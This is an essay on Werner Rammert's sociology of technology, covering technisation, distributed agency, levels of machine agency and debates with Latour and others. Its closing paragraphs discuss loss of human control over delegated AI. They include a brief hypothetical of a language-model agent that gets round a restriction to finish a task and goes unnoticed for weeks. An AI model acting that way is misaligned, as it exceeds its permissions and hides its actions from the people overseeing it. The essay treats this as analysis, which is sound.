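In a case study for the group, Stubbe compared how engineers built a robotic hand with how artists built a media installation. Stubbe found much the same sequence in both, which suggests that science and art do not have separate logics of innovation. The makers first used materials, gestures and stories to present an object that was still partly imaginary, then used the material itself to suggest what it might become. What they called new differed between the workshop, a conference and a conversation with the visiting sociologist.

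Another study examined the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under which emission cuts in one country can count towards another's climate targets. Its development began with an energy-saving project involving the World Bank, a Norwegian climate fund and a Mexican agency, and later included forestry projects, companies and campaign groups, so it was not the purely political innovation it appears to be.

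According to its proposal, the group was to study how innovation differs between areas of society. Passoth and Rammert admitted that the cases often did not fit this question, and saw this as evidence that the boundaries between the areas are dissolving. They may be right, but the group had chosen cases of innovation, and several of them, such as art in public space, obviously crossed boundaries. To show that the mixing is new, they would have needed comparable cases from earlier decades. Rammert's account of the telephone suggests that technical, commercial and cultural novelties were already mixed then.

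#### Can anyone plan the new?

The organisation theorist Günther Ortmann, one of the book's contributors, had doubts about deliberate innovation. He argued that people looking for something new can't know where or how to look, since otherwise it wouldn't be new, so inventions and innovations depend heavily on luck. This is a good argument against managers who promise innovation on schedule, but a weaker one against the group's thesis, because people can search more systematically and in more places than before, even if they still need luck to find anything.

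The sociologist Andreas Reckwitz offered a rival account in the same book. He agreed that the demand for novelty has spread across society, but saw the deeper change in a culture that values creativity and the aesthetic appeal of new things. On this view, a flash mob is typical because it surprises people, not because anyone has studied how innovation works. Both accounts could be right about different fields, and a handful of case studies can't show which is more general.

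### Former staff and the "Berlin keys"

Schubert became professor of the sociology of science and technology at TU Dortmund in October 2021, and dean of its social sciences department three years later. He had worked on INKA as a junior researcher and then spent most of the 2000s at the institute in Berlin.

Rammert's successor, Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, had helped to found socionics before joining INKA. He had probably taken over by 2016, when he published *The position fields of technology*, a TUTS paper on social roles in networks of people and machines. By then the unit had added innovation to its name, becoming *Technik- und Innovationssoziologie*.

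Schulz-Schaeffer kept the working papers going and continued to work with members of the INKA team. He wrote *Lokative Medien* (Schulz-Schaeffer and Lettkemann 2018), on location-based media in public spaces, with Eric Lettkemann. He wrote *The social construction of human-robot co-work by means of prototype work settings* (Schulz-Schaeffer, Meister and colleagues 2020) with Martin Meister, the first author of the INKA report, and others. It returned to INKA's question of how people and machines can work together, this time with robots.

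In 2019 Schubert and Schulz-Schaeffer edited *Berliner Schlüssel zur Techniksoziologie* ("Berlin keys to the sociology of technology"), a collection of work that had begun in Rammert's unit or that its members had discussed there. The title refers to an old type of Berlin door key that Bruno Latour made famous among sociologists. After opening the door, residents could get the key back only by locking the door again, so the mechanism enforced a house rule.

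According to TU Dortmund, the editors saw the contributors as an open discussion group with related interests rather than a school. That seems fair, since the unit's papers ranged from close observation of operating theatres to theories of social roles. The publisher's 2023 English edition is a machine translation, so readers who want Rammert's exact terms will need the German.

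## The main books and the theory of distributed agency

Rammert developed his theory in essays, and his two main theoretical books are both collections. *Können Maschinen handeln?* ("Can machines act?", 2002) is a volume by several authors that he edited with Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer. *Technik – Handeln – Wissen* ("Technology, action, knowledge", 2007, second edition 2016) collects thirteen of his own pieces, including the long paper he and Schulz-Schaeffer wrote for the 2002 book. He also edited *Technografie* (2006), a volume on technography, with Cornelius Schubert.

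Rammert's subtitle for the 2007 book describes it as steps towards a pragmatist theory of technology and society. In the preface he admitted that the book could not yet supply a full pragmatist sociology of technology, because he had written the chapters at different times and for different occasions. In all of them, though, he wanted a concept of technology that covers more than apparatus and a concept of action that is not limited to human beings by definition.

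### Technisation

Rammert's concept of technology starts from an activity, which he called technisation. People technise something when they put actions, things or signs into a fixed scheme that they can repeat and that reliably produces an expected effect. He adapted the idea from the philosopher Hans Blumenberg. The scheme always needs a carrier, and Rammert distinguished three forms according to what the carrier is:

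| Carrier | Form of technisation | Technical example | Non-technical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human bodies | Habitualisation | A training drill | Going for a stroll |
| Physical things | Mechanisation | A machine tool | Jean Tinguely's art machines |
| Signs | Algorithmisation | A computer program | A poem |

The Swiss sculptor Tinguely built clattering machines with no practical use. They have wheels and motors, like a machine tool, but they aren't meant to produce a reliable result. Rammert counted the dancing of a chorus line as technical, although it involves no machinery, because the dancers follow a fixed scheme.

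The carrier still matters. A surgeon can break off a trained movement and improvise, whereas a mechanism repeats the same movement exactly and never tires. Programs are easy to copy and change. Rammert thought sociologists had focused too much on machines and so missed how often drill and the division of labour came before them. The pyramid builders had levers and ramps, but they also needed coordinated gangs of workers and methods of calculation.

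The concept is useful for studying places such as operating theatres, where trained staff, machines and software each do part of the same job. Its weakness is that it covers too much. For example, Rammert listed the genetic code among the technical examples, which is odd because he defined technisation as a practice and nobody devised the code.

### Why he left the question open

In *Technik und Handeln*, their paper in the 2002 volume, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer doubted both parts of the traditional view that people act and machines merely function. Biologists and psychologists had shown how much of human conduct depends on heredity, drives and reflexes, and people carry out many tasks by routine. Machines were also becoming less predictable. The first industrial robots followed one fixed program, but by 2002 service robots were steering round obstacles in busy rooms and finding a charging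 station when their batteries ran low.

Rammert (2002) argued in *Technik als verteilte Aktion*, a lecture given that July, that sociologists need a new theory only if a new technology has features that existing concepts don't capture well. He thought technology now had two such features, machines' growing capacity for action and the way activities were spread over people, things and symbols.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's main argument is that sociologists should investigate whether machines act, not settle the question by definition. Defining action as conscious human conduct rules machines out, and calling everything that has an effect an actor counts them in, whatever anyone observes. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer wanted concepts that allow either answer. They followed the mathematician Alan Turing, who had replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a questioner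 can tell a machine's written answers from a person's. They likewise asked when and how people attribute action to something.

They also argued that the line between actors and non-actors has moved before. Late medieval and early modern lawyers extended legal capacity from human beings to associations and companies. Until a reform in the 1970s, German criminal law did not recognise that a mental illness without a physical cause can remove guilt. These cases show that societies revise their idea of a responsible actor, but they give little reason to expect that it will come to include machines, since both cases involve people, whether as individuals or as members of a company.

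### How an action spreads

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer introduced distributed agency with the question "Who flies the tourists to Tenerife?" It is equally correct to say that the pilot, the airline or the tour operator does, because the flight also depends on acts other than the pilot's, such as radioing the plane's position, selling the tickets and renting a slot at the airport. Theorists who begin with one person and one deed have already divided this stream of activity, so the two sociologists began with the whole stream and then asked who or what contributed to it.

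People also say that the plane flies the tourists, or that the autopilot lands the plane. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer conceded that this wording proves nothing, since any object can be the subject of a sentence, and none of these devices would do its part alone. But observers can check how the work is divided by finding out whether the pilot can still interrupt an automatic sequence and whether the software can correct the pilot's mistakes.

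The 2002 paper treated the distribution of an action over several acts and over several human actors as one dimension. In the 2007 preface, Rammert separated the two, so that an action can be distributed in three ways: over several acts, over several actors, and over different kinds of bearer (people, machines and programs).

Rammert called the whole arrangement a hybrid constellation. He preferred "constellation" to "system" or "network" because the parts keep realigning, especially when something goes wrong. He drew here on the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, who was aboard an American warship when its automated navigation equipment failed at a critical moment. Hutchins saw the crew work out the ship's position together, using charts, compasses and sighting instruments, without any one person holding the whole calculation in their head.

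An operation under anaesthetic shows the same thing in normal conditions. The anaesthetist first supports the patient's breathing by hand, then leaves much of the work to a ventilator, monitors and automatic injection pumps. According to Rammert, the anaesthetist's central task is to set up, adjust and watch over this arrangement between the patient's body and the machines. He thought a simple hand-operated ventilator played so small a part in the action that the language of mechanics was enough to describe it.

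### The levels of agency

Because contributions differ so much, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer divided agency into levels. They took the criteria from the British sociologist Anthony Giddens, who had treated them as aspects of a single concept of action. They acknowledged that separating these criteria went against his intention.

At the lowest level, to act is to bring about a change, so it makes no difference whether a bank clerk or a cash machine counts out the money. The middle level also requires the ability to act differently. If a customer suddenly wants less money, and only in small notes, the clerk can do that, whereas a cash machine in 2002 carried on with its program.

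The highest level adds intentionality, which the authors defined by whether someone uses the vocabulary of beliefs, goals and intentions to control or interpret the behaviour. Their example was a kind of software agent programmed in these terms. Such an agent keeps a goal until it reaches it or finds it unattainable, and keeps a commitment until it fulfils it or the other party releases the agent from it.

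Each level also has degrees. The middle level ranges from choosing between a few given options to generating new ones. The right level for comparing people and machines depends on the situation. If people in some setting count as acting merely because they have an effect, observers should not demand more of a machine there.

In their 2002 paper, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer answered the objection that machines have agency only because people attribute it to them. They argued that people also attribute intentions to each other, since they can't observe them directly. People learn from their society which motives count as an explanation, and then take them for plain facts about a person. As evidence that people attribute agency to machines, the two cited experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in which volunteers found a computer more helpful when a symbol marked it as part of their own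 team, although it behaved exactly like the other team's computer. In *Deutung und Delegation*, Schulz-Schaeffer (2008) gave the example of people who scold their computers and so treat them as the culprits.

### A driver, a car and the traffic

Braking shows how the parts of the theory fit together. In an older car, the driver's foot works the brakes through a fixed mechanism. In the newer cars that Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer described, pressing the pedal only starts the process. A computer takes hundredths of a second to compare the car's speed, weight and the grip of each wheel, then changes the driver's command to prevent a skid. In 2007 Rammert added that some expensive models also took account of the distance to the car in front.

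On their scale, the driver acts at all three levels, since he or she wants to slow down, could have done something else and can explain why. The hydraulic parts only have an effect. The computer is in between. It brakes differently on ice than on a dry road, but its programmers have limited its options, and describing it as having beliefs would add little.

The constellation also extends beyond the car, to navigation services and the surrounding traffic. Rammert devoted a chapter of the 2007 book to such an intelligent traffic system. He argued that intelligent driving results from the interplay of driver, vehicle and surroundings, so anyone who considers only what the driver's foot did may misjudge a skid.

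The 2002 paper also predicted that the future of cars lay in systems adapted to a human driver, and said that engineers were by then testing fully automatic driving only as an experiment. Commercial driverless taxis have since proved this prediction wrong. The concept of distributed agency still applies, because a driverless taxi depends on a passenger who chooses the destination, a company that decides where the car may go, and staff who help when it gets stuck.

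### Dewey, Mead and Latour

Rammert took from John Dewey the idea that who is acting and what is having an effect only become clear in the course of a situation. An experimenter does something, meets resistance and adjusts. The sociologist Andrew Pickering had described the development of particle detectors in this way, with physicists and equipment alternately taking the active part. He concluded that the inventor's original intention could not explain the finished detector.

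Rammert took his theory of how actions acquire meaning from George Herbert Mead, who argued that meaning arises between people as they respond to each other's gestures, rather than inside one person's mind. Rammert extended this to exchanges between people and objects, which he called "interactivity" to distinguish them from interaction between people. The extension needs some defence, because the people in Mead's theory can see themselves from the other's point of view. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer pointed to programs that adjust to a user's earlier behaviour and called this reflexive in a certain sense, though it is a much weaker ability than the one Mead described.

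Rammert argued with the French sociologist Bruno Latour more than with any other theorist. Latour helped found actor-network theory, in which researchers describe people and things in the same terms. He recommended finding out what a thing does by imagining what people would have to do without it. A speed bump, for example, slows drivers down, and a heavy weight on a hotel key gets guests to hand the key in at the desk.

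Rammert accepted this as a way of observing. He defended Latour against the charge of denying that people and things differ, and praised his study of Aramis, a failed project for driverless trains in Paris. Latour showed how the technology and the clashing interests of the people involved changed together, where critics could have blamed the failure on one or the other. When the designers enlarged the cars to hold twenty passengers, for example, the project gained new supporters but bored its ambitious engineers, and the test passengers disliked sharing a driverless car with so many strangers.

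Rammert disagreed with Latour about what to do with such descriptions. In one of Latour's examples, a person seeking revenge picks up a revolver, and the two become a "hybrid actor" with a new aim, to take revenge by shooting. Rammert thought this described the chain of events more precisely but lost the differences between the people and things in it. If a speed bump and a negotiating program are both simply actors, a researcher can't express that only the program has options. He and Schulz-Schaeffer also suspected that in some of his case studies Latour treated objects as actors because of his theory rather than the evidence. A defender of Latour could reply that the levels reintroduce the old bias, because they place an ability modelled on human beings at the top. Rammert's scheme is still the more useful of the two for comparing machines.

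Rammert later called Latour his "sparring partner". In the preface to the 2016 edition, he reported that the book had also found readers in media studies, theatre studies and robotics, and that its ideas had gone into a federal funding programme on human–technology interaction. These are his own claims about his influence, though others could check the one about the funding programme.

### Can machines only behave?

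The most serious objection to the theory predates it and comes from the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch. In 1998 they distinguished behaviour, which is observable movement, from action, which is behaviour that someone intends. They argued that machines can copy a human action only if people always perform it with the same movements. People vary their movements in most actions according to how they understand the situation. On this view, a machine never acts, however flexible it becomes.

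Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer replied that Collins and Kusch had assumed their conclusion, since one of their premises was that machines "can merely behave". This criticism is fair, but a similar one applies to the reply. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer defined intentionality through the use of a vocabulary, which made it much easier for a machine to qualify. A programmer can label part of a program an "intention" without settling whether the program intends anything in Collins and Kusch's sense. The middle level isn't very demanding either, as it begins with simple if–else rules. The degrees within each level were meant to deal with such cases, but Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer called their remarks on the degrees cursory and in need of further work.

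Some philosophers objected that saying that machines act is a category mistake, which means applying a word to the wrong kind of thing. Rammert (2003), in *Technik in Aktion*, answered that engineers and ordinary people already know, without philosophers' help, that machines don't act as people do. He also doubted that a strict division between people and technology could give designers any guidance beyond drawing boundaries and imposing bans. His second point is better, because engineers who have to divide a task between a pilot and an autopilot need finer distinctions. The first is weaker because people can know the difference and still use the wrong word for what machines do.

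The practical worry is that if an action belongs to a whole constellation, everyone involved can avoid responsibility by blaming another part of it. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer thought the law already dealt with this problem. After an air accident, investigators study the flight recorder and work out what the pilot, the software, the engines, ground maintenance and air traffic control each contributed. Courts then assign responsibility in much finer detail than a choice between human and technical error would allow.

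This answers part of the worry, because it shows that people can trace a distributed action without blaming everything on the pilot. But when software fails, the manufacturer or the airline pays the damages. The courts therefore support Rammert's account of how causes are spread, but not the idea that a machine can share responsibility. Rammert was less confident later. In his 2018 lecture looking back on his computer studies, he said it was hardly possible any longer to hold individual actors responsible for the form and consequences of such technology, and called for closer study of how power is distributed.

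### His view of AI's future

In the same lecture, Rammert recalled predicting some twenty years earlier that AI would become interactive, distributed and embodied, and said that all three had happened. On the question of who would be in control, he saw the danger in delegation. A business agent with power of attorney has to stay within the client's instructions but decides how to carry them out, and people hand the same kind of power to software. He did not think AI would seize power consciously or on its own initiative, as it does in science fiction films.

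He thought this became risky once systems could change their own rules in ways that people could no longer follow. A system that ranks possible goals for its users already influences which one they choose. People might also become unable to intervene, because the consequences had become too complex, and unable to supervise, because they no longer understood how the system reached its decisions. All this could happen unnoticed while the system was still carrying out their instructions. He urged people to watch for the point at which they gave up control out of convenience.

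He said this in 2018, before companies gave AI agents based on language models broad access to the internet. Part of his warning would apply if such an agent got round a restriction to finish a task and its owners noticed only weeks later, because they would have missed what it was doing on their behalf. But the agent would not necessarily have gained power over their goals, and they might still be able to stop it.
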